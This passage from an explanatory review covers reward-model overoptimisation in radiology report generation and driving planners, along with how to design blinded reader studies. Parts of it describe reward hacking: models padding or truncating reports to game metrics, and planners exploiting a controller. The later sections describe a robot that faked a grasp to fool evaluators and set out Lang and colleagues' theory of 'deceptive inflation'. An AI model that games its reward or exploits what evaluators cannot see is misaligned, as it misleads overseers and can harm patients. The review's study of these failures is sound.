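*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Correcting for length during training did not prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

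Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to pin down. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* on the squared distance *d*², the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

In tests of the dependence on *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. Extra comparisons help only a little. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the achievable gain by about 15%.

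Their theory also suggests setting *K* at roughly ln(*pM*), where *p* is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to any one input. For a radiology team with 1,000 comparisons and a *p* of 0.01, *K* would be about 2.3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 26 drafts. But *p* is theoretical and a team would struggle to measure it, so the formula is a reason for caution and not a practical way to set *K*.

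All three studies used language models and AI judges. A perception team can expect a similar rise and fall, but it has to find the turning point for its own system.

### Report metrics as training targets

*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) tuned the same chest X-ray model on four different rewards. Each run lasted 300 steps and scored about 1.2 million drafts. The table shows the results on new X-rays. Higher is better in the three score columns. GLEU measures word overlap.

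| Reward used in training | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert, 14 findings | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 improved only RadGraph-F1, and cut the reports to less than half their length. It also raised that score less than any of the other three rewards did, possibly because the researchers trained on a stricter version of the metric than the one they report. A developer who watched only the training target would have seen a small improvement and missed that the model had become much worse at reporting the 14 findings.

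Training with GREEN makes reports longer instead. Hein and colleagues used it to choose between drafts, then trained on those preferences with DPO. The reports of one model, CheXagent, grew from 56 words to 140, or 2.51 times the original length, and most of the extra text was repetition. The preferred drafts in the training data were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones.

The length gap in the labels was a poor predictor of how much longer the reports would become after tuning. For a newer model, CheXagent-2, the preferred drafts were 19.3% longer, but tuning made the reports only 1.30 times as long. That brought them to 61 words, close to the radiologists' average of 58. The increase also depended on the training method. On the same preference data for CheXagent, tuning made reports 1.13 times as long with one method and 2.51 times as long with DPO, the lowest and highest increases.

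To discourage padding, Hein and colleagues took each report longer than the reference and divided its GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the reference's. A report twice as long as the reference therefore got half its original score. They used this corrected score only to choose the training settings, and the DPO reports came down to 69 words. The correction does not penalise reports that are too short.

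More recent studies have found subtler trade-offs. In *SDR*, tuning a small model on one version of the reward raised its CheXbert score from 0.755 to 0.778 but lowered its RadGraph-F1 from 0.224 to 0.160. For CT reports, *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) found that RadGraph gave the weakest gains of the rewards it compared. Training on the word-overlap metric ROUGE raised the share of findings the model reported from 12.9% to 24.8%, but accuracy on their location fell from 68.0% to 64.6%, possibly in part because the newly reported findings were harder to locate.

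These studies mostly compare one automatic metric with another. They show clearly that a gain on the training target does not always carry over to other measures, but they do not show how many of the changes a radiologist would notice or mind.

### Driving scores as training targets

PDMS, the rule-based driving score that preceded EPDMS, records whether a car drives in the right direction but gives this no weight. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything PDMS does count. One path in each pair went against the traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.00002.

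Tuning a model to raise its reward can worsen its driving in ways the reward misses. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive-2B from 0.863 to 0.905, but its score for driving in the right direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967, and its planned paths became more than three times as jittery.

Fu and colleagues looked at extended comfort, which measures whether consecutive plans are consistent and is not part of PDMS. Reinforcement learning lowered it from above 85 to 27.5 and 21.5 in two versions of ReCogDrive, and from 63.7 to 19.7 in Qwen-Drive. EPDMS, which includes extended comfort, fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points in these systems, although PDMS rose.

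Zhu and colleagues rescored the outputs of the same systems and found that EPDMS rose by about 2 points out of 100. The two results may differ because extended comfort needs two consecutive plans, but this rescoring used only one per scene. When they ran the official two-stage test, extended comfort fell steeply for ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, and the change in overall EPDMS was too small to distinguish from zero.

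The most worrying result comes from a test of how the car carries out its plans. PDMS passes each plan through a simulated controller, which smooths out abrupt movements before scoring. Zhu and colleagues ran 288 difficult scenes twice, once with this controller and once with the car following each plan exactly. The car made a new plan every half-second.

| System | Change in score after tuning, with controller | Change in score after tuning, plan followed exactly |
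|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

Tuning reduced Qwen-Drive's road departures from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased them from 26 to 111 when the car followed its plans exactly. In an earlier set of runs, 83% of the tuned system's plans included slowing down, but each new plan tended to replace the predicted slowdown with a higher speed. The controller may have hidden such faults, although the researchers have not isolated the cause. A real car's controller will differ from both simulated versions, so a team should test a tuned planner with the controller the car will use.

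Anyone who read the PDMS formula could have seen that it had no weight for direction, but a learned reward model has no formula to check for such gaps.

### Systems that manipulate the reward model

All of the failures above can happen without the system knowing that it is being scored. Gao and colleagues also considered systems that actively manipulate the reward model. They thought their own models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to do this, but found it plausible that later systems could. They warned that their formulas might then no longer hold.

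Whether a perception system could manipulate its reward model depends on how the system is built. A program that only outlines tumours has no obvious way even to represent the reward model, but a report-writing system built on a general language model might. Gao and colleagues raised this possibility but did not observe it, so it is a reason to test such systems rather than evidence that they behave this way.

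### How the usual safeguards fail

The drift penalty is the most common safeguard. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early, because the true score depended on how far the system had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised the reward at a given distance but not the true score, so it widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Gundersen and colleagues used a drift penalty in all their runs, and training on RadGraph-F1 still shortened the reports by more than half. Distance is also a poor measure of danger, because a system that starts writing "left" instead of "right" in a few reports has hardly moved.

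Other developers combine several reward models, hoping their errors will cancel out. Suppose five reward models each overrate 1% of drafts, and the team uses the lowest score. The chance that all five overrate the same draft is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but still 1% if they all learned the same artefact from the same labels.

Shen and colleagues tried an ensemble for filling in missing parts of pictures, ranking the candidates by their average position across nine reward models. They tuned two image models and had GPT-4 grade the results on two benchmarks. In all four tests, the ensemble scored between HPSv2, which prefers bright pictures, and PickScore, which tends to prefer plainer ones. The ensemble avoided the risk of choosing the worse of the two, but it did slightly worse than the better one alone. The biases of HPSv2 and PickScore happened to be opposed, whereas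 reward models trained on the same radiologists' preferences are more likely to share a bias.

A metric kept out of training gives some independent warning. Gundersen and colleagues kept GREEN out for this purpose, and it exposed the failure of RadGraph-F1. But GREEN can give longer reports higher scores, which they suggest may be why the models trained on BERTScore and GLEU beat the RadCliQ model on it. All these metrics also rely on the same reference reports, so any errors in those reports affect every metric.

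The warning weakens further if the team uses the metric to make decisions. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions by a "held-out" metric is best-of-20 sampling against that metric. The team then needs a separate measure that has played no part in training or selection.

Developers can also restrict what the system can produce. NoRD, which chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, was the exception in both driving studies. Its score improved with both ways of executing the plans, and in Fu and colleagues' test its extended comfort fell by only 1.85 points. The fixed set may be the reason, but NoRD also started from a much lower score, which left more room for real improvement. Such a restriction can also exclude an unusual manoeuvre needed in an emergency.

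### Asking experts during training

Since each safeguard can fail without warning, experts need to see the outputs while training is still under way. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Save the system at several points during training. Space these checkpoints by distance from the starting model, because the early part of the curve changes fastest.
2. At each checkpoint, generate fresh drafts for about 200 cases that played no part in training.
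3. Have experts compare each draft with one by the starting model, without knowing which is which, and mark any significant error.
4. Plot the share of comparisons the checkpoint wins against the share that the reward model predicts.
5. Stop when the two part by more than the margin of error, or when significant errors become more common. Go back to the last checkpoint that passed.
6. Have experts label drafts from the checkpoint that failed, including some of those with the highest rewards. Add these labels to the training data, train a new reward model and continue from the checkpoint that passed.

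The results might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Wins predicted by the reward model | Wins according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% |
| B | 70% | 66% |
| C | 80% | 64% |
| D | 90% | 52% |

With 200 cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The gap at B could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap at C is too large for that, so the team would return to B and label drafts from C. The experts' figure barely changes between B and C, so someone watching only that figure might have continued to D. Reviewing the four checkpoints would take each expert about 27 hours at one minute per draft.

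Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that relabelling is worth the effort. If a team covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional true score of *βd* ln *k*. With *α* at 1, *β* at 0.5 and a distance of 2.7, one round gives a score of 1.36, and four rounds would add about 1.9. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same in every round. The formula also breaks down when the rounds become very short.

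Relabelling mainly corrects the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar outputs. It doesn't remove the part of each gain that comes from luck, so the reward will still overstate progress. Once a new reward model has been trained on the drafts from checkpoint C, the team needs other drafts to test it on.

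## Testing the tuned model's outputs with blinded experts

A team can use expert checks during training to decide when to stop, but it needs a separate final test. The team kept the checkpoint that did best with those experts on those cases, so part of that checkpoint's lead may be luck. The final test is a blinded reader study on new cases, with experts who neither labelled the training data nor helped choose the checkpoint. Researchers have run many such studies on radiology reports, and the same design suits tumour outlines or planned paths drawn on driving footage.

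### Choosing what to compare

A study needs to compare the tuned model with the untuned model to see whether tuning helped, and with radiologists' own reports to see how close the system is to current practice. The second comparison is not enough by itself, since the tuned model may match radiologists only because the untuned model already did.

Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, made only the second comparison. They tuned MARL-Rad, a system of four cooperating models, on a reward that summed CheXbert accuracy, RadGraph-F1 and the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L. Six physicians then compared its reports on 10 chest X-rays with the radiologists' originals, and the overall vote was nearly even. The physicians never saw reports by MedGemma, the starting model, so their votes can't show that tuning improved anything,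 though Baba et al. take them as a sign that the gains on automatic metrics are more than overfitting. On GREEN, which was not part of the reward, the score for full reports on the Boston X-rays rose only from 0.388 to 0.398.

Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025), in *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, compared a model before and after tuning. They applied DPO to pairs in which the preferred report was the patient's own and the rejected report was another patient's, chosen at random. A radiologist with 15 years' experience then compared the two versions' reports on 100 X-rays, preferring the tuned model's report in 33 cases and the original model's in 7, and finding no difference in the other 60.

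The choice of readers can also affect the comparison. In Phadke, Suresh and colleagues' *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (2026), a study by the company Rad AI and a cancer centre, ten clinicians judged the closing summaries of 200 CT reports. Four of them were the radiologists who had written the originals, and they slightly preferred their own text to a custom AI model's. Three independent radiologists showed no preference. The original writers' preference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but people may recognise their own wording, so a team should not ask experts to judge their own reports.

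Expert readers should also judge the model's outputs against the image itself. For *DobicVLM* (2026), a report-writing model tuned on rule-based rewards, four Nigerian physicians rated anonymised reports on 69 X-rays against the radiologist's report. As with the datasets for testing scorers, raters using this method can miss any omission that the two reports share.

### Hiding the source

*MRI2Rep* (2026) describes careful blinding. Two radiologists received 100 liver MRI scans in random order, each with one report. An AI model had written 40 of the reports and radiologists the other 60, but the two readers didn't know the proportion. One reader accepted 75% of the AI's reports and 95% of the radiologists' reports, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. Afterwards they said they had used no systematic strategy for spotting the AI's reports.

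The paper also gives a kappa of 0.97 between the two readers, which is inconsistent with these acceptance rates. The rates imply that the readers disagreed about at least two AI reports and three originals. Their raw agreement was therefore at most 95%, and kappa can't be higher than raw agreement.

*MRI2Rep* used different patients for the two kinds of report, so part of the gap might come from harder scans in one group. Showing readers both reports on the same scan removes that problem but makes it easier to guess which is which.

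Some researchers test whether readers can tell AI reports from human ones. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists saw an AI report and a radiologist's report side by side and had to pick the one written by a human. This measures how human a report sounds, but a report can sound human and still miss a gallstone. Asking readers to identify the source is more useful at the end of a preference study, as a check on the blinding. If they are right far more than half the time, their preferences may partly reflect what they think of AI.

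### Enough readers and enough cases

Samokhin and colleagues' result looks decisive at first. A sign test sets the ties aside and asks how often 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 33 to 7:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=33}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.00004$$

The tiny p-value means that this radiologist would very probably prefer the tuned model on other X-rays of the same kind. It provides no evidence about any other radiologist, because the test includes only one.

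A second opinion would be useful on the improvements Samokhin and colleagues report. They don't mention blinding, and they describe the tuned model's reports as more detailed, which a reader may like even when the details are wrong. One of their examples of improvement describes a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the right, then a small to moderate one on the same side.

A reader study samples both readers and cases, so its uncertainty has a part for each. If *R* readers each judge the same *C* cases, the standard error of the average result is

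$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reader}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{C} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{RC}}$$

The result is the share of reports on which readers favour the tuned model minus the share on which they favour the original. For Samokhin and colleagues' radiologist, it is 33 − 7 = 26 points. We assume that this figure has a standard deviation of 20 points across radiologists, 35 across cases, and 45 from everything else. The 35 and 45 together roughly match the spread in the study's 100 results, but the 20 is a guess, because one reader isn't enough to estimate how much radiologists differ.

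| Readers | Cases | Judgements | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 14.9 |

Under these assumptions, a lead of 26 points is only 1.25 standard errors from zero, and giving the same radiologist 400 more X-rays would hardly reduce the error. Dividing the 500 judgements among ten readers cuts the error by more than half. The error is larger with fifty readers on ten cases than with ten readers on fifty cases, because ten cases are a poor sample of patients. The last row has the design of the MARL-Rad study, and its error is so large that an even vote is compatible with a substantial lead for either side.

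The 60 votes in a study like that are not independent, because they share physicians as well as cases.

### Better, or not much worse

A team should test whether the tuned model is superior to the untuned one, meaning that experts prefer its outputs more often than the untuned model's, by a margin too large for chance to explain. Tuning carries risks, so it isn't worth doing if the outputs don't improve.

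The standard can be lower when the system is compared with radiologists, because a slightly worse draft may still be useful if a radiologist checks it and using it saves time. The team then tests for non-inferiority, which means showing that the system is worse by less than a margin fixed in advance. It calculates a confidence interval for how much worse the system is, and the system passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence, since a small enough study will miss almost any difference.

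Whether two error rates count as comparable depends on the margin of difference allowed. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X, a model built by Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 X-ray studies, with three reviewing each report. They marked at least one critical error in 4.6% of the AI's reports and 3.0% of the original reports. The researchers call these rates comparable, although the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006).

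MAIRA-X's rate of critical errors was 1.6 points higher than the radiologists', with an interval from about 0.3 to 2.9 if the two published margins of error are treated as independent. MAIRA-X would therefore pass if the test allowed an excess of 3 points and fail if it allowed only 2. But allowing 3 points would mean accepting an AI that makes critical errors at twice the radiologists' rate.

A hospital can calculate the margin from the harm it will accept. Suppose the system will draft 10,000 reports a year and the radiologists who check them catch 80% of critical errors. If the hospital would tolerate at most 20 more uncaught critical errors a year, the drafts can contain at most 100 more. Out of 10,000 reports, that is a margin of 1 percentage point.

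The margin can also be a ratio, which may lead to a different conclusion from the difference in percentage points. In Sharma and colleagues' study, over 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three reviewers, so three senior radiologists re-examined every report with a critical flag and decided by majority. Removing the doubtful errors lowered the rates to 3.1% for the AI's reports and 1.2% for the radiologists' originals. The gap hardly changed, at 1.9 percentage points, but the AI's rate went from about 1.5 times the radiologists' to about 2.6 times.

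Teams also have to choose the outcome measure in advance. In *CXR-LLaVA*, radiologists found 51.3% of an AI model's reports acceptable without revision, close to the 54.0% for the original reports. When reports that needed minor revision were also counted, the figures were 72.7% and 84.0%. The model also had nearly twice as many unacceptable reports, 22% against 12%. A team that chose its measure after seeing these ratings could report either that the model nearly matched the original reports or that it did clearly worse.

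A "preferred or equal" rate also needs careful reading, because it counts ties in the model's favour. *Toward Clinically Acceptable Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) tested CXRMate-2, a model tuned by reinforcement learning on a reward for similarity in meaning to radiologists' reports. Three consultant radiologists compared its reports with the originals on 120 X-ray studies, blinded and in random order. They preferred the generated report or rated the two equal in 45% of ratings, and preferred the radiologist's report in the other 55%. If the two sources were equally good, the "preferred or equal" rate would be 50% without ties and higher with them. The paper treats non-inferiority as still to be achieved, mainly by missing fewer findings.

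### What the larger studies found

The best-known early study is *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, in which 27 radiologists in the United States and India evaluated a model called Flamingo-CXR. According to Huang, Zhu and Ni's *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026), the AI's report was equal or preferred in 77.7% of 300 cases in one dataset and 56.1% of 303 in another. Preferences varied widely among the radiologists. Sharma and colleagues cite a critical error rate of 18% for the model's reports on the Boston X-rays, so a model can do quite well on preference and still make dangerous mistakes.

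*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest reader studies of 2026, compares five models on X-rays from 478 emergency patients at a hospital in Seoul. Three chest radiologists each judged six reports per patient, one from each model and one from the radiologist on duty, for a total of 8,604 judgements. In the table, a "serious miss" is an unacceptable error that matters for the patient.

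| Report by | Median words | Acceptable, at most minor revision | Serious miss | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 84.5% | 5.3% | 82.9% |
| Radiologists | 5 | 74.3% | 13.9% | 78.1% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 71.4% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 65.6% | 24.5% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 63.7% | 25.9% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 41.1% | 43.0% | 88.0% |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on both acceptability and serious misses, and the difference is far too large to be chance. At least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai. The comparison may also be biased in AIRead's favour, because a national strike by junior doctors left senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their normal work for part of the period, and reports with a median of five words leave out a lot. But some radiologists may have seen the patient's CT scan before finishing their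 report, which would have helped them.

Readers could probably tell some of the sources apart without labels, since report lengths were as different as 5 and 275 words. One of the three readers consistently gave MedGemma's long, list-like reports lower marks for clarity. The statistical model accounted for some readers being stricter overall and some patients' cases being harder overall but, as described, not for a reader being stricter with one particular system. The p-values may therefore overstate how well the results would hold with other radiologists.

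Lim and colleagues compared finished systems with one another, and Sharma and colleagues had readers compare MAIRA-X with radiologists. These are the strongest reader studies, but neither tested a model before and after tuning, so developers can learn little from them about whether a reward model worked as intended. Most of the evidence on that question still comes from small studies.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies of AI-written medical reports and rated the risk of bias as low in none, moderate in 15, high in 72 and serious in 14. They also found no two studies with outcomes similar enough to combine.

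### A report written without the image

Every reader study should also include a fixed report that describes every patient as normal. This report is trivial to produce and doesn't depend on the image, so if a system's reports can't beat it, the study hasn't shown that reading the image helped.

Radiologists had read 32.6% of the X-rays in Lim and colleagues' study as normal, so a baseline that reported every X-ray as normal would have matched their conclusion in about a third of cases. Lingshu's 41.1% acceptability looks much less impressive by comparison.

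For each of seven datasets, Corbière and colleagues built a normal report from the training data and compared it with AI models' reports, using RadMatch to count significant errors. On chest X-rays, 6 of 30 runs (each run is one model on one dataset) had significantly fewer errors than the normal report. On CT, 38 of 41 runs had significantly more. Of the other three CT runs, two did better than the normal report, both on the same chest CT dataset, and one was level with it.

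The CT models lost mostly because their reports contained invented findings. The models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report, more than the number of significant findings they got right. In one dataset, 84% of the reports from a model called Merlin stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy. Among patients whose reference report described a prostate, the figure was 86%.

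The baseline also shows how hard a dataset is. On mostly normal chest X-rays, the best model averaged 0.37 significant errors per report, only slightly fewer than the normal report's 0.38. On one abdominal CT dataset, the normal report averaged 5.34.

These results rest on RadMatch, an automatic metric from the same team at the company Raidium. It penalises real findings that the reference report omits, and a normal report avoids this penalty because it mentions no abnormality. Corbière and colleagues calculated that on two of the CT datasets, 43% to 69% of the best run's unsupported claims would have to be harmless or true for it to match the normal report's score. That much error in the references seems unlikely, but only radiologists looking at the scans could check.

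A model that makes fewer errors isn't necessarily safer, either. The normal report misses every tumour, but a model that finds half of them and invents one false finding for each tumour it finds might have the same error count. Radiologists who judged both could weigh the missed tumours against the false alarms. They would soon recognise a report that never changed, so the team should vary its wording, for instance by using randomly chosen real reports on healthy patients.

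### Correcting many automatic scores with a few expert judgements

Prediction-powered inference combines a small reader study with a reward model's scores. The team scores a large set of outputs with the reward model, has experts judge a random sample of them, and uses the sample to estimate and remove the reward model's bias.

Suppose the reward model passes 92% of 10,000 reports as good enough. Experts judge 300 of them. In that sample the reward model has passed 18 reports that the experts reject (6%) and failed 3 that they accept (1%). The corrected pass rate is

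$$92\% - 6\% + 1\% = 87\%$$

The uncertainty comes mainly from the sample of 300. Score each sampled report 1 if the reward model wrongly passed it, −1 if it wrongly failed it, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a variance of 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0675}{300} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{10{,}000}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

The experts' 300 judgements alone would give a margin of 3.8 points. The team would need about 490 to reduce it to 3.0, so using the reward model saved about 190 expert judgements.

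The saving depends on how often the reward model and the experts disagree. If the reward model wrongly passed 9% and wrongly failed 5%, the corrected rate would be 88% with a margin of 4.2 points, wider than the 3.7 points from the expert judgements alone. The team can avoid this by giving the automatic scores less weight when they are poor, down to zero if necessary.

Each system needs its own sample of expert-reviewed reports. Suppose the same reward model passed 80% of the untuned model's reports, and its wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out, so the true pass rate was also 80%. Tuning would seem to have raised the pass rate by 12 points, to 92%, when the true gain was about 7. Applying the untuned model's correction to the tuned model would not fix this overestimate, because tuning has increased the number of reports that the reward model overrates.

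The same reasoning applies to language models used as judges. The automatic judge in *MRI2Rep* accepted 61.8% of the AI's reports, while the two radiologists accepted 75% and 70%. *MRI2Rep* calls this strictness a desirable conservative bias. Correcting for the bias would be safer than relying on it, because a judge that is strict with one system may be lenient with another.

The margin of error still covers only the choice of reports, and not the choice of experts.

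### Whether a preferred draft is useful

Readers in a preference study look for the better report, but radiologists at work want to finish a correct one quickly. A draft that readers prefer can still take longer to fix than a new report would take to write. Studies of usefulness therefore measure time, edits and the quality of the final report.

Some studies report large time savings. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to report a chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI drafts, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and radiologists detected 90.8% of cases of a widened central chest, up from 84.3%. That study's corresponding author worked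 for the developer.

Other results are mixed. Huang and colleagues cite AI assistance that cut the reading time for brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds, while AI-drafted summaries increased both editing time and the amount of text changed. In the turnaround study, the largest time saving came on normal X-rays, so a fixed normal report might have produced much of that saving. Testing this would require a study that gives radiologists the fixed report as a draft.

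Faster work has not obviously made reports worse. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from AI drafts wrote reports with an average quality score of 4.36, against 4.12 for those without drafts. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* studied AI drafts in routine use and found that radiologists documented faster with no loss of quality. That study was not randomised and used the radiologists as their own controls.

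The largest set of results comes from Aidoc, the company that makes the drafting tool First Read. Its preliminary results, released in November 2026 and reported in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), cover more than 20,000 cases. Specialists who didn't know which reports had involved the tool found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. Blinding the reviewers protects against favouritism, but better radiologists or easier scans could still explain part of the gap unless use of the tool was randomised.

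Fluent writing may also lead a radiologist to overlook what a draft leaves out, a form of automation bias. Readers can separate fluency from accuracy when asked to. In Lim and colleagues' study, radiologists rated 88.0% of Lingshu's reports as clearly written but accepted only 41.1%, and the model had reported 16.3% of the lung opacities visible on same-day CT scans. A radiologist who spends 12 seconds on a normal-looking X-ray with a confidently worded draft hasn't been asked to judge the two separately, and may not do so.

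A team can measure the effect by giving radiologists some drafts with a known omission. Suppose that radiologists working alone miss a certain kind of nodule in 20% of X-rays. They miss it in 8% when a draft mentions it and in 35% when a fluent draft omits it. If the system mentions such nodules in a share *c* of cases, the overall miss rate is 8*c* + 35(1 − *c*) per cent. This is below 20% only when *c* is above about 56%. A system that mentions the nodules less often would make these radiologists worse at finding them, even if they preferred its drafts.

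The experiment should also include drafts from the untuned model. If tuning has made the writing more convincing without making the findings more accurate, readers will prefer the tuned drafts and correct fewer of the errors in them.

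## Errors that experts share and errors too rare to see

A reader study can show that experts prefer a tuned model's outputs, but the preferred outputs may still be wrong or dangerous. All the experts may have missed the same tumour, or the model may make a fatal error so rarely that it never came up in the study. Collecting more preferences from the same experts on the same images solves neither problem.

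### When experts miss the same thing

Suppose 1,000 chest X-rays each contain a small nodule, and a panel of radiologists misses it in 200 of them. The table compares four models with the panel's labels and with the truth.

| Model | Agreement with the panel | Nodules found |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel exactly | 100% | 800 |
| Finds every nodule | 80% | 1,000 |
| Finds 100 that the panel missed, but misses 100 that it found | 80% | 800 |
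| Misses the panel's 200 and another 200 | 80% | 600 |

A tester with only the panel's labels would rank the copy first and could not tell the other three apart. Tuning makes this worse, because a reward model fitted to these labels gives higher scores to drafts that call the 200 chests normal, which trains the system to stop reporting nodules it can detect.

A larger panel helps only if its members miss different things. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't report seeing it. If three of them had been picked at random to decide by majority vote, they would have recorded the gorilla only 6% of the time.

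Screening programmes provide better estimates of how much experts miss in practice, because doctors follow the patients afterwards. In the first round of the US National Lung Screening Trial, chest X-ray readings missed 26.5% of the lung cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year, and low-dose CT readings missed 6.2%. In the US Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, readings of about 1.7 million mammograms missed 13.1% of the breast cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year.

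These rates include tumours that nobody could have seen on the image and some that grew later. But many missed tumours are visible. Researchers on the Mayo Lung Project went back to earlier X-rays of patients with tumours in the outer lung and could see about 90% of the tumours. They knew where to look, so that figure overstates what a careful reader would have found at the time.

Outlines have the same problem. In 2017 Priester and colleagues compared outlines of prostate tumours on MRI with the tumours after surgeons had removed the prostate. The tumours had on average three times the volume of the outlines. A program that reproduced the outlines exactly would get a perfect Dice score but leave out most of the tumour.

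### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

A system can also learn to exploit what its evaluators cannot see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. People watched video clips and chose the better of two attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, rather than by collecting more comparisons.

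Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this failure into a theory. An evaluator sees an observation *o* and forms a belief *B* about what really happened. She then rates the output by the value she expects under that belief. Standard preference learning takes her ratings at face value, so it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

where *s* is what really happened and *G* is its true value. Training then maximises how good the outputs look to her.

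The following example of this effect includes only X-rays on which radiologists see nothing wrong, and assumes that 3% of them contain a nodule that the program can detect. The values below are illustrative.

| Draft | Value without a nodule | Value with a nodule | Value the radiologist expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal chest" | 1 | −10 | 0.67 |
| "Possible nodule, CT advised" | 0 | 5 | 0.15 |

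A program that always writes "normal chest" gets an average rating of 0.67, which is also its true average value. A program that reports the nodule whenever there is one has a true average value of 1.12, but its average rating is 0.65. Preference learning therefore selects the worse program. The radiologist would choose the warning only if reading it raised her estimate of the probability of a nodule above about 6%.

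Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the system gets better ratings while evaluators overestimate its outputs more. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. They also define a second failure, overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. An example would be a draft that lists twelve normal findings to reassure the rater when the doctor needed one line.

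They prove that a system that is the best possible according to the evaluators, but not in truth, must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best system that the evaluators would not have ranked top. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation. It also covers DPO. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the theorem shows which way training pushes a system but does not predict how far a particular system will go. The gap between the evaluators' judgement and the truth would disappear if they knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, which no radiologist does.

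One response is to model what the evaluator believed, as Lang and Forré (2025) propose in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In the robot example, this would mean treating the evaluator's approval as approval of a successful grasp, because she thought she saw one. In four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though they consider one of those successes luck.

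The method can't recover information that the evaluators never had. If a lung with a hidden nodule looks identical to a healthy one to every radiologist, their choices reveal only the average value they place on the two possibilities, even with unlimited comparisons.

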